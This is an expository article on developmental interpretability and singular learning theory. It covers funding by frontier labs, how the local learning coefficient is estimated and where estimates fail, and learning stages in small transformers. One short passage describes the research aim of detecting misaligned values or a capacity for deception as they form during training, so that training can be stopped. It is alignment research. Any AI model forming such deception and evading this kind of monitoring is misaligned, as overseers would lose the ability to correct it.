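# Interpretability from training dynamics and singular learning theory, and why frontier labs rarely fund it

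## What the method is and what the claim of neglect says

Developmental interpretability studies a neural network's internal structure by examining how that structure forms during training. Its main measuring tools come from singular learning theory (SLT), a branch of mathematical statistics that Sumio Watanabe founded. A small nonprofit called Timaeus and a handful of university collaborators have done most of the work. The companies that train the most capable general models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (the "frontier labs"), appear to have done very little of it.

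A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. Large language models have billions of them. Training starts from random values. The network makes predictions on a batch of examples, such as the next word in a passage, and a formula called the loss scores how wrong the predictions were. An algorithm called gradient descent then computes which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss, and moves every parameter slightly that way. The usual version is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD) because each step uses a random batch of the data. Each setting of all the parameters can be pictured as a point on a landscape whose height is the loss, with training as a walk downhill. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at one moment during training.

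Most interpretability research examines models after training. Mechanistic interpretability, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines as aiming to understand the computational mechanisms behind a network's capabilities, usually looks for the components of a trained model that carry out a given computation. Developmental work compares checkpoints from throughout training to find out when each piece of structure appeared. For example, in *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*, Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues measured the loss landscape around a language model throughout its training. They found that training divided into distinct stages, which they could connect to changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure.

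The argument for the method is that performance alone can hide important differences between networks. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *You Are What You Eat* that two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers in essentially different ways. They can therefore behave differently on inputs unlike those in the training data, and tests on familiar inputs would not reveal this.

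### Why parameter counts mislead

A toy network with two parameters, *a* and *b*, multiplies its input *x* first by *a* and then by *b*. The settings *a* = 2, *b* = 3 and *a* = 1, *b* = 6 both turn *x* into 6*x*. So does every other pair whose product is six, and no amount of data could distinguish them. If the correct output is always zero, the solutions are all the pairs in which *a* = 0 or *b* = 0. On a graph, these form two lines that cross at the origin. Away from the crossing, one parameter can change without affecting the output as long as the other stays at zero. At the crossing, either parameter can change, but not both at once. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, which is where singular learning theory gets its name.

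Real networks have this freedom everywhere. For a ReLU, a common type of artificial neuron, doubling the weights that lead in and halving the weights that lead out leaves the network's output unchanged. Daniel Murfet, the mathematician who brought SLT to AI alignment, said in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (Filan, 2024) that generic symmetries like this are rather boring. He finds it more interesting that different solutions to the same problem have different amounts and kinds of freedom, or "degeneracy", depending on how they solve it.

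Much of classical statistics assumes that models don't have that degeneracy, so every setting of the parameters gives a different model and every small change alters it. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) shows what goes wrong when someone applies the classical results to neural networks. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard way to compare models, penalises a model with *d* parameters and *n* data points by (*d*/2) log *n*. Deep networks have so many parameters that, by this criterion, almost nobody should ever choose one. But the derivation holds only for non-singular models. Watanabe's corrected version replaces *d*/2 with the learning coefficient, which can be much smaller.

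In simple cases, the learning coefficient is half the number of directions in which moving the parameters changes the model. Murfet gave Filan the example of a model with ten parameters whose loss, near the solution, is a sum of eight squares. Eight of the parameters affect the loss there and two don't, so the coefficient is four. Developmental researchers try to measure the local learning coefficient (LLC), which is this quantity around one particular setting of the parameters.

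SLT is a theory of Bayesian learning, in which the learner spreads probability over all parameter settings and revises that spread (the "posterior") as data arrive. The benefit of a better fit grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the penalty for complexity grows only with the logarithm of that number. If solution B fits better than solution A by 0.01 per example but its learning coefficient is 10 higher, then at 1,000 examples B gains 10 units from its fit and loses 69 to its complexity, so A has nearly all the probability. At 10,000 examples, B gains 100 and loses 92, and the probability has moved to B.

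In SLT, "phase transition" means this switch of the posterior from one region of parameters to another. Machine-learning researchers often use it for any sudden change during training. The two kinds of change may not coincide, because nobody trains a large network by Bayesian inference. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that SGD does not necessarily find the parameters that are most probable under the posterior. Murfet told Filan that the step from the Bayesian prediction to SGD had no rigorous justification, and that one could only check whether something similar happens with SGD.

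### The 2023 agenda

In 2020 Murfet and his co-authors wrote that SLT had made "little inroads" into the theory of deep learning. Interest came from people working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what humans want. Jesse Hoogland, who later became executive director of Timaeus, wrote an accessible introduction, *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, while in a training programme for alignment researchers. He was enthusiastic about the theory, but said his biggest source of doubt was the unclear link between Bayesian inference and SGD.

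The two communities then held a joint summit in 2023, with Watanabe as keynote speaker. After the summit, on 12 July, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) set out the agenda in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, proposing to understand networks one phase transition at a time. They took the name from developmental biology, which explains an organism by how it develops from an embryo. One motivating example was the abrupt appearance of "induction heads", components that help a language model continue a repeated pattern.

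*Towards Developmental Interpretability* described a modest hope and an ambitious one. The modest hope was to detect structural changes as they happen and trace them to a subset of the weights, which would show when and where to apply other safety tools. The ambitious hope was to intervene before misaligned values or a capacity for deception had formed, or to abort the training run. Watanabe has since given a reason for wanting more than a direct reading of the weights. In *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024), he observed that many parameter settings play the same role in a singular model, so checking the parameters cannot show whether learning has followed the designer's intention.

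The founders also listed ways the agenda could fail. Only a few important structures might form in phase transitions, while the rest accumulate gradually. Transitions might occur so often that nobody can sort the important ones from the noise, or each might involve most of the network, leaving researchers no better off. The structures might also be too isolated from one another to explain the whole model. In a later review of the post, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy called the agenda one of the most interesting in existence but said SLT was missing an account of how Bayesian inference relates to SGD and of what makes neural networks special among singular models.

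The programme has since widened. *SLT for AI Safety* (2025) describes a chain in which patterns in the training data shape the loss landscape, the landscape shapes how the model develops during training, and that development shapes the algorithms in the final weights. If researchers could partly reverse this chain, they could work out which data would produce the algorithms they want.

### What "labs rarely fund it" could mean

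Resolution, a large nonprofit that researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in 2026, clearly states the broad complaint behind the claim of neglect. It argues that most safety research at AI labs has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical, and that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at frontier scale. The founders have a stake in this diagnosis, since it is their case for starting a new organisation. The diagnosis also concerns alignment theory in general, of which developmental interpretability is a small part.

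Applied to developmental interpretability, the claim could mean any of four things:

- Frontier labs employ no team that works on it.
- They give no money to outsiders who do.
- They publish no research that uses its methods.
- They do not use the methods in practice, so that nobody consults an LLC before deciding whether to continue a training run.

Evidence for one of these does not establish the others. A company with no in-house team could still pay a university group, and a single employee could publish a paper on the LLC even if the people who run the company's training never look at it. Outsiders will find use in practice the hardest to rule out, because labs have commercial reasons to keep their training diagnostics private.

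It would be risky to claim that frontier labs never fund SLT through outside grants. UK AISI reports that OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to a £27 million pool for alignment research, and the pool's first 60 grantees include projects in learning theory. Learning theory is far broader than SLT, so this shows only that lab money has come close to SLT work. The large identifiable sums for SLT researchers are philanthropic. They range from $1,557,000, recorded in Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025), to $160 million for a much broader portfolio, reported in Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

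The researchers did not expect labs to adopt their techniques straight away. In *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Hoogland told Filan that Timaeus did outreach so that it could hand techniques to the labs "at some future date". If labs did not use the techniques in the first years, that is therefore weak evidence of neglect.

### Three proposed reasons, and what each would predict

One proposed reason for the neglect is that a developmental study needs many checkpoints, or saved copies of a model, and a new measurement on each. If this requirement deters labs, it should deter them from all research that compares checkpoints, with any tool. It should matter less for another use of SLT that Hoogland described to Filan, which needs only the finished model. Researchers examine the geometry around that single snapshot and see how it shifts when the data change. Labs that compare checkpoints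 with other tools, or that ignore the snapshot methods as well, must have some other reason for neglecting SLT.

Another possible explanation is that the theory takes a long time to produce useful results. The 2023 plan set aside six months for sanity checks before anyone built new tools, with safety applications to come later still. If labs are impatient, they should be just as reluctant to fund other basic science with no near-term use, and they should become more interested soon after the method produces something a training team can apply. Resolution supports this explanation by warning that researchers who join a lab to pursue alternative approaches can find it hard to avoid being drawn into urgent work. Evidence that a lab has funded other slow, curiosity-driven research on neural networks would count against it.

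The remaining proposed explanation is that the results come from small models. In 2024 Murfet told Filan that the evidence for stages came from language models of around three million parameters, and that it was unclear whether phases and phase transitions matter in very large ones. If this explains the labs' lack of interest, their interest should be low while the results concern tiny networks and visibly higher once the same measurements work at billions of parameters, a scale that Resolution says Murfet's research at Timaeus has reached. There is already some evidence against this explanation. Hoogland told Filan that Anthropic's own work on induction inspired the two-layer models in one Timaeus study, so at least one frontier lab has considered very small networks worth studying. Even so, it could want larger results before committing staff to someone else's method.

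### Rival reasons

These explanations all assume that labs would want the method if it were cheaper, quicker or better proven. Lab researchers may simply doubt singular learning theory (SLT), and there are many reasons to. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* constructs a model in which the function with the lower learning coefficient is the less plausible guess, and concludes that SLT reveals little about how networks generalise. In the discussion below the post, a defender of SLT conceded that it gives no deep reason why neural networks in particular generalise well, and said its value lies in the study of phase transitions and emergent structure. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* raises a different worry, that the theory is exact only in the limit of infinite data and that its errors for high-dimensional networks could be enormous at realistic amounts of data.

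Other objections concern the theory's usefulness more than its truth. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) builds on SLT but finds its tools not completely suitable for locating degeneracy inside a model. *Dead Directions* (2026) similarly objects that Watanabe's framework contains the information, but not in coordinates that practitioners have readily available. These objections don't show what people at frontier labs think. If doubt is the real cause of the neglect, some of those people should have objected publicly, or tried the LLC and dropped it. Complaints about cost would not settle whether doubt is the cause, since a lab that doubts the theory will find almost any number of checkpoints too expensive.

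Another possible reason labs rarely fund this work is that evaluations and mechanistic interpretability already answer the questions they care about. If so, we would expect labs to be using their own tools to investigate when and why behaviours emerge in training.

Finally, there may be too few people to hire. Murfet and his co-authors write that SLT requires knowledge of Bayesian statistics, empirical processes and algebraic geometry, among other subjects, and Murfet told Filan that hardly anyone outside Watanabe's circle had studied Bayesian learning in singular models in depth. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* estimates that the whole area, including work that does not use SLT, has 10 to 50 full-time staff. If the shortage of people is the main obstacle, labs that hire someone with the training should start using the method. But Resolution's founders,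 who have this training, considered joining a lab and decided against it, partly because they want to be free to warn others if they find that alignment is harder than the labs hope.

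## The local learning coefficient and how it is estimated

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how quickly the room around a trained network's parameters shrinks as the tolerance for error gets tighter. Suppose training has reached a minimum of the loss, and a researcher accepts any nearby setting of the parameters whose loss is less than ε above that minimum. The accepted settings fill some volume of parameter space. As ε gets very small, that volume follows the law

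volume ≈ *c* × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(*m* − 1)

Here λ is the LLC and *c* is a constant. The whole number *m*, the "multiplicity", controls a correction that disappears when *m* is 1. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted the law from Watanabe's theory to the neighbourhood of a single minimum. The paper first appeared as *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient*. A post based on that version, *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, predicted that these techniques would become a standard part of the alignment toolkit.

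### Small cases with numbers

The simplest case is a single parameter *w* whose excess loss is *w*². To keep the excess loss within ε = 0.01, *w* must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, which is a tenth of the interval from −1 to 1. If the excess loss is *w*⁴ instead, *w* can go as far as 0.32 in either direction, so about 32% of the interval qualifies. Reducing ε to 0.0001 leaves 1% of the interval in the first case and 10% in the second. The qualifying share is proportional to ε^(1/2) in the first case and ε^(1/4) in the second, and these exponents, 1/2 and 1/4, are the LLCs.

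The same arithmetic works with two parameters, *u* and *v*, if each share is a fraction of the area of the square where both run from −1 to 1.

| Excess loss | Parameters | LLC | Share left at ε = 0.01 | Share left at ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w*² | 1 | 1/2 | 10% | 1% |
| *w*⁴ | 1 | 1/4 | 32% | 10% |
| (*u* + *v*)² | 2 | 1/2 | 9.8% | 1.0% |
| *u*² + *v*² | 2 | 1 | 0.79% | 0.0079% |
| *u*²*v*² | 2 | 1/2 (multiplicity 2) | 33% | 5.6% |

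When the excess loss is (*u* + *v*)², only the sum of the parameters matters. Raising *u* and lowering *v* by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the model has the same LLC as a one-parameter model, 1/2. When the excess loss is *u*² + *v*², each parameter matters separately and adds 1/2 to the LLC. A regular (non-singular) model with *d* parameters therefore has an LLC of *d*/2.

In many singular models, the LLC can still be found by counting directions. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives exact LLC values for a tiny network that compresses six inputs into two hidden units. Its solutions arrange the inputs as the corners of a polygon. Moving from a pentagon to a hexagon fixes three parameters that were previously free, two weights and a bias, and raises the LLC by 3/2, from 7 to 8.5. The loss falls from about 0.069 to 0.048,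 so the hexagon fits better but is more complex.

The last row of the table describes the earlier toy network of two multiplied parameters, for which counting directions is not enough. When the correct output is always zero, the network's solutions form two crossing lines. The LLC is 1/2 everywhere on these lines, but the multiplicity rises from 1 to 2 at the crossing, which leaves much more room there at any given tolerance.

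Curvature, which many older measures of flatness rely on, affects only the constant *c*. The share of nearby weights with excess loss below ε is a tenth as large for 100*w*² as for *w*², but both shares shrink in proportion to the square root of ε. Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates. Rescaling the weights around a ReLU neuron, for example, changes the curvature but not the LLC.

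The LLC measures complexity in a limited sense. For small errors, it is roughly the number of extra bits of precision the parameters need to halve the error. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* objected that a model with a low LLC need not compute a simple function, and Lau and colleagues agree. Their example is a one-parameter model that computes *w*⁸*f*₁(*x*) + (1 − *w*⁸)*f*₂(*x*), where *f*₁ is a simple function and *f*₂ is a random lookup table. The LLC is 1/2 at *w* = 1, where the model computes the simple function, and 1/16 at *w* = 0, where it computes the table. The LLC therefore measures how much precision this particular model needs to represent a function. Lau and colleagues think the LLC may track the simplicity of the function more closely in real neural networks, whose parameters are more like source code than tuning knobs, but they have not shown this.

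### From a volume to an average loss

Nobody can directly measure these volumes in a network with millions of parameters. According to Hitchcock and Hoogland's *From Global to Local* (2025), the only known way to calculate the LLC exactly is resolution of singularities, an algebraic procedure that is intractable in general. Researchers instead estimate the LLC by randomly sampling parameter settings near the trained one and measuring how much worse they perform.

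The draws follow a rule that makes high-loss settings rare: the probability of a setting falls off as exp(−*n*β × excess loss), where *n* is the number of training examples and β is an adjustable "inverse temperature". If the excess loss is *w*², the average excess loss of the draws is 1/(2*n*β). If it is *w*⁴, the average is 1/(4*n*β). Multiplying by *n*β gives 1/2 and 1/4, which are the two LLCs. This is the idea behind the estimator of Lau and colleagues:

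estimated LLC = *n*β × (average loss of the draws − loss at the trained point)

With 10,000 examples and the recommended β of 1/log *n*, *n*β is about 1,086. The draws then have an average excess loss of about 0.00046 in the *w*² landscape and half that in the *w*⁴ landscape, even though the *w*⁴ draws typically lie almost five times as far from the minimum.

The recommended β comes from a 2013 theorem by Watanabe. At this β, the total loss of the draws over all *n* examples exceeds the total loss at the minimum by about λ log *n* on average. This excess is the complexity penalty from Bayesian learning, and with enough data, dividing it by log *n* recovers λ.

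Under the theory, the draws should stay inside a small region around the trained point, but a hard boundary is difficult to enforce in a high-dimensional space. Lau and colleagues instead used a pull towards the trained point that gets stronger with distance. They conjecture that this gives the same answer under suitable conditions on the strength of the pull, and leave the proof to future work.

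### Running the sampler

The draws come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a method that Welling and Teh introduced in 2011. It resembles ordinary training with added noise. An estimate for one checkpoint goes as follows:

1. Load the checkpoint and choose the temperature, the strength of the pull (γ) and the step size.
2. Take a random batch of data. Record the loss on it and compute the gradient.
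3. Move the parameters slightly downhill and slightly back towards the checkpoint, then add a small random kick to every parameter.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for hundreds or thousands of steps. This sequence is one chain. Start several more chains from the same checkpoint.
5. Discard the early part of each chain, the "burn-in", when the loss is still climbing away from its starting value.
6. Average the remaining losses, subtract the loss at the checkpoint and multiply by *n*β.

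Each step changes the parameters *w* by (*s*/2) × [−*n*β × gradient + γ(*w*\* − *w*)] plus noise of variance *s*, where *s* is the step size and *w*\* is the trained parameters. The gradient and the pull toward *w*\* keep the parameters near the minimum, while the noise pushes them away. After burn-in these effects should balance, and the level at which the loss settles gives the estimate.

Each setting affects the result in its own way:

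- A higher β keeps the draws at lower losses. The theory recommends 1/log *n*, but practice varies. For a small language model trained on about 5 billion tokens (pieces of text), Lau and colleagues used 1/log 100.
- The strength of the pull decides how large a neighbourhood the chain explores. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes the target: the neighbourhood should be large enough to take in the whole minimum but not so large that it includes others nearby.
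- Lau and colleagues found the step size to be the most important setting. If it is too small, the chain does not get far enough from its starting point and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors inflate the estimate or the chain blows up entirely. To detect such errors, they borrow the acceptance test of an older, more exact sampler, and recommend choosing a step size at which the average acceptance probability is 0.9 to 0.95.
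- The chain must run until its loss is truly flat, because even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate. In their experiments on deep linear networks and image classifiers, Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90% of each chain.
- Extra chains show how much the result depends on chance. Lau and colleagues ran four per network for a classifier of handwritten digits and 20 for the small language model.

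Plain SGLD uses the same step size for every parameter. This works badly when the loss landscape is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, because a step small enough for the steep directions barely moves the parameters in the flat ones. Researchers working with larger models therefore often use a preconditioned version, which adapts the step size to each parameter. The most common type is based on RMSProp, a standard training algorithm, and takes smaller steps for parameters whose recent gradients have been large. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses a sampler of this type to extend the LLC to agents that learn from rewards, replacing the loss with regret, the gap between an agent's reward and the best available.

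### The refined LLC

A single LLC for a whole network does not show which part has changed. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) introduced versions of the LLC for studying internal structure and applied them to individual attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from earlier words to later ones.

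To estimate the refined LLC of one component, the researcher freezes every other parameter at its trained value and lets the sampler move only that component's parameters. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes the result in terms of a head's "slack", meaning how far its parameters can vary without much increase in the loss. More slack means a lower refined LLC. Researchers can also restrict the data, for example by computing the loss only on computer code, because a parameter that matters a great deal for code may have little effect on the loss for other text.

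The refined LLCs of a model's parts need not add up to the LLC of the whole model. If the excess loss is (*u* + *v*)², freezing either parameter leaves the other with an LLC of 1/2, so the two parts add up to 1 while the whole model has an LLC of only 1/2. If the excess loss is *u*²*v*², the whole model also has an LLC of 1/2 at *u* = *v* = 0, but each part has an LLC of 0 because freezing one parameter at zero lets the other take any value without changing the loss. A head with a low refined LLC may therefore still matter in combination with others.

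### Tests against known values

The best evidence for the estimator comes from deep linear networks, whose exact learning coefficients Miki Aoyagi worked out in a paper published in 2024. These networks multiply the input by a series of matrices with no nonlinear step in between, so they can compute only what a single matrix could. Because one matrix can be split into several in many ways, their loss landscape is highly degenerate.

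Lau and colleagues randomly generated more than 500 of these networks, with about a thousand to 100 million parameters, and compared the estimates with Aoyagi's formula. The estimates were accurate across the whole range, even when the researchers first trained the network with SGD and measured at the minimum it found, as they would have to do in practice.

This test has some gaps. Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all the best solutions, but the researchers measured the LLC at one solution chosen at random. They expected the difference to be small but were not certain. They also had to tune the sampler separately for each range of network sizes, with steps 25 times smaller for the largest networks than for the smallest. Their tuning advice also comes mostly from deep linear networks, so the test provides little evidence about how well that advice works for other kinds of model.

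Hitchcock and Hoogland turned the comparison into a benchmark for samplers. Their version can produce points with different degeneracy within the same network, which makes it harder for a sampler to do well by getting only the network's overall size right. They tested five common samplers on models of up to roughly 100 million parameters, and SGLD with RMSProp-style steps captured the local geometry most accurately. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) also reports that this sampler matched the known LLC of a deep linear network better than plain SGLD did.

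Nobody has proved that these samplers should work. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that the existing guarantees for SGLD rest on assumptions that fail for deep linear networks with more than one layer, because the gradient grows too fast far from the minimum. For a loss of *w*⁴ the gradient is 4*w*³, so a plain gradient step with a step size of 0.01 moves the parameter from 10 to −30, and the next to 1,050. The estimates are still good, presumably because the chains start at a minimum and stay close to it, but Hitchcock and Hoogland call the lack of a theoretical explanation an open problem.

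For ordinary nonlinear networks there is less to check against. On a small ReLU network, Lau and colleagues compared SGLD with the more exact sampler whose acceptance test they had borrowed, and the two agreed for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. Their estimates were also very consistent between training runs. A digit classifier with 1.9 million parameters had an estimated LLC of around 1,000 in each of 80 runs. But a biased estimator can be consistent too. For large transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, the true value is unknown. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), Urdshals, Lau and colleagues therefore looked for indirect confirmation in how far such models can be compressed.

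Mathematical proofs about the LLC are slowly covering more cases. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives an upper bound on the LLC for networks with one hidden layer and smooth activation functions. Take a network with one input, one output and four tanh hidden units, and suppose the correct output is always zero. To find the bound, add the numbers 1, 3, 5 and 7 in order for as long as the total does not exceed 4, the number of input weights. Only the first two fit, and the bound is half the number that fit, so the LLC is at most 1. A regular model with the same eight weights would have an LLC of 4. With a single input the bound matches the values already known, but with two or more it can be too high. Bounds like this could expose an estimate that is far too large, though so far only in networks much simpler than a language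 model.

### Where the estimates go wrong

The most common problem is that the estimate depends on the sampler's settings. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes an experiment that measured the same trained model many times, changing only these settings. The estimates differed by orders of magnitude and changed steadily with the strength of the pull toward the trained weights.

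An example with one parameter shows how this can happen. Suppose the excess loss is 0.001*w*², a very shallow valley. The true LLC is 1/2. With 10,000 examples and a pull of γ = 1, the estimator gives 0.34. With γ = 100 it gives 0.01, because the pull confines the draws far more tightly than the loss does. Lau and colleagues used both values of γ in their experiments, on different networks. Weakening the pull does not always help, since it can let the chain drift into a neighbouring minimum, and in very large models the draws can leave the region where the network still makes the same predictions.

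Researchers often tune the estimator's settings by hand. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) lists the settings for five experiments on small networks, with step sizes ranging from 0.00001 to 0.003. *A Basin-Selection Perspective* concludes that estimates are difficult to compare exactly with theoretical values, and that they can be meaningfully compared with each other only if the settings stay the same.

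Lau and colleagues followed this rule for ResNet18, a standard image classifier. They fixed the sampler's settings after a calibration run and varied how they trained the network. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all produced lower LLCs and better accuracy on new images. The training loss could not have revealed this difference, because it reached zero in most cases. The true LLC of ResNet18 is unknown, but the ranking does not depend on it. However, fixed settings may suit some checkpoints better than others. A few chains diverged or gave negative estimates, and the researchers removed them by hand.

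The LLC cannot be negative by definition, so a negative estimate clearly indicates an error. It means that the draws had a lower average loss than the checkpoint. This can happen at a true minimum if the chain moves away to a lower one. To prevent that, Lau and colleagues suggest smaller steps, shorter chains or a stronger pull toward the checkpoint, each of which risks exploring too little. A negative estimate can also occur because the checkpoint was not at a minimum. This second cause matters more for developmental interpretability, which depends on measuring networks during training, while the loss is still falling.

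Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, shows that on a slope with no curvature, the estimator returns a value unrelated to degeneracy: −(*n*β)² × (slope)² / γ. With 10,000 examples, a slope of just 0.01 contributes about −1.2 when γ = 100 and about −118 when γ = 1.

Cai's alternative builds on Imai's 2019 method, which uses how much the loss varies among the draws instead of its average, so it doesn't need to subtract the loss at the checkpoint. But each loss is computed on a random batch of data, which adds noise. Cai estimates that noise by evaluating each draw on several batches, then subtracts it. In five training runs of a small digit classifier, the noise made up 77.5% of the raw measurement at epoch 40 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The raw measurement fell between epochs 40 and 100 in every run, whereas the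 corrected one dipped in mid-training and then rose again.

The correction does not remove the effect of the slope. On the same plain slope, Cai's measure is as large as the usual one but positive, so he treats it as an LLC only where the checkpoint is at a minimum and other conditions hold. With the usual estimator, a rise between two mid-training checkpoints could mean that the network has become more complex, or only that the slope has levelled off.

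## Detecting stages of learning across checkpoints

SLT predicts that a Bayesian learner will learn in stages, because the balance between fit and complexity shifts as data accumulate. The theory expresses this balance as a "free energy", a term from physics. The free energy of a region of parameter space is minus the logarithm of the weight that the learner gives to that region, so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. Around a minimum of the loss,

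free energy ≈ *n* × loss + λ × log *n*

Here *n* is the number of training examples, the loss is the average per example at the minimum, and λ is the LLC. Suppose region A has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, while region B has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 40. B fits better but is more complex. With natural logarithms, their free energies are:

| Examples | Region A | Region B | More probable region |
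|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,092 | 5,268 | A |
| 31,000 | 15,603 | 15,604 | Almost even |
| 100,000 | 50,115 | 49,461 | B |

The crossover occurs when *n*/log *n* equals the difference in LLC divided by the difference in loss, which is 30/0.01 = 3,000. This happens when *n* is about 31,000. The switch is abrupt because a region's probability depends exponentially on its free energy. At 30,000 examples, A is more than 10,000 times as probable as B, but by 32,000, B is about 6,600 times as probable as A.

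The formula leaves out some smaller terms, including how much probability each region had before any data arrived. They make little difference here. Even if B had started with 500 million times less probability than A, the crossover would move only to about 33,200 examples. They matter more when the crossover comes at a few hundred examples. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* points out that a change in the starting probabilities can delay or eliminate a transition.

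A problem with many solutions can produce a series of these switches, typically to solutions with lower loss and higher LLCs. If two solutions fit equally well, the loss terms cancel and learning favors the one with the lower LLC.

### Bayesian and dynamical transitions

In real training, by contrast, SGD follows a single path through parameter space, often on a dataset of fixed size. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Zhongtian Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish the Bayesian switch from a "dynamical transition", in which training stays for a while near one critical point, where the slope of the loss is zero, and then moves quickly to another. On a graph of the loss, this looks like a plateau followed by a drop.

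Chen and colleagues looked for both kinds of transition in the tiny network that arranges six inputs as the corners of a polygon. It has only 18 parameters, so they could calculate the exact loss and LLC of many of its solutions. They used these values to predict that the Bayesian posterior would switch from a pentagon to a hexagon at about 600 examples. They tested this by drawing parameter settings from the posterior at different dataset sizes, with ten datasets for each size, and counting the corners of the resulting polygons. The switch came between 600 and 700 examples. Below about 400 the polygons were hard to classify, so the experiment provides little evidence about smaller datasets.

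They then trained the same network with SGD on 1,000 examples. Some runs started near a square, and 400 others started from settings drawn from the posterior at 100 examples. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus at the values they had calculated for particular polygons. Solutions with lower loss had higher estimated LLCs, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". Some estimates were negative, so their order is more informative than their size.

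However, none of the SGD runs went from the pentagon to the hexagon, the transition that the theory had predicted for the posterior. Some went instead to a variant of the pentagon with one positive bias. This variant has the same LLC as the hexagon, 8.5, but a higher loss (0.062 compared with 0.048), so the two main terms of the free energy favour the hexagon at every dataset size. Chen and colleagues note that a Bayesian transition may have no counterpart in training if the two regions are far apart or a high barrier separates them. The move to the hexagon might also be possible but very unlikely at any given step.

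They proposed a one-way connection, the "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis". It holds that whenever SGD moves from one region to another, a Bayesian transition between the same two regions also occurs at some dataset size. Their analysis supported this for most of the transitions they saw and was inconclusive for two.

The hypothesis doesn't predict when in training a transition will happen, and it requires only that the two regions swap places in the posterior's ranking, even if a third region has nearly all the probability. But it does rule some things out. If SGD moved to a solution with both a lower loss and a lower LLC, there would normally be no Bayesian transition behind the move, because the new solution would have ranked higher in the posterior all along.

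### Stages in small transformers

The polygon network's loss has clear plateaus, so a researcher could find its stages from the loss alone. Language models are harder because their loss usually falls smoothly. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to find stages in two small transformers by estimating the LLC at checkpoints throughout training. One was a language model with two layers of attention heads and about three million parameters. The other learned to do linear regression from examples in its input.

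The researchers put the stage boundaries where the LLC curve levelled off, which does not require knowing in advance what the network will learn. They then checked the stages against separate measurements of the network's behaviour and internal structure. The language model first learned which tokens tend to follow which, then longer common phrases, and later developed induction heads. The LLC curve divided this progression into stages that the loss curve did not clearly show.

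The boundaries came from the geometry, independently of the behavioural measurements, so the agreement between the two is evidence that the LLC tracks something important. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had committed to a list of behaviours beforehand and shown that these changed more at the LLC boundaries than at random ones. A network is always learning something during training, so a researcher who checks enough behaviours will probably find one that changes in any given stage.

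The language model also departed from the pattern of loss falling as the estimated LLC rises. In one stage, while early parts of the induction mechanism were forming, both fell. The simple trade-off between loss and complexity does not predict this. The problem could lie with the theory or with the estimator, which is less reliable while the loss is falling than on a plateau.

To find out where such changes happen, Wang and colleagues measured refined LLCs for individual attention heads in the same kind of two-layer model. The heads' curves were similar early in training and then gradually separated, with a characteristic pattern for each type of head. Restricting the data as well showed which kinds of text a head was specialising in. Combining the two measurements led them to a previously unidentified circuit for common multi-token phrases. This is closer to the aim of the 2023 agenda because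 it traces a change to particular components.

In some cases, a network loses an ability that it had earlier in training. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied an example of this in transformers trained on linear regression problems. Each input contains pairs of numbers that follow a hidden linear rule, and the network has to predict the next output. There are two good ways to do this:

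- Estimate the rule from the pairs in the input, using something like ridge regression, a standard statistical method that favours small coefficients. This works for rules the network has never seen.
- Work out which of the rules from training is being used. This is more accurate on the training problems but may fail on new ones.

When the training data contained an intermediate number of rules, the transformers first used the general method and later switched to the specialised one. To see the switch, Carroll and colleagues compressed the networks' outputs at many checkpoints into a few dimensions and plotted each network's path on the same graph. They explain the switch as a trade-off between loss and complexity. The general method is simpler, so the network learns it first. The specialised method is more complex but has a lower loss on the training problems, and this advantage eventually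 outweighs the added complexity. Their LLC estimates supported this explanation.

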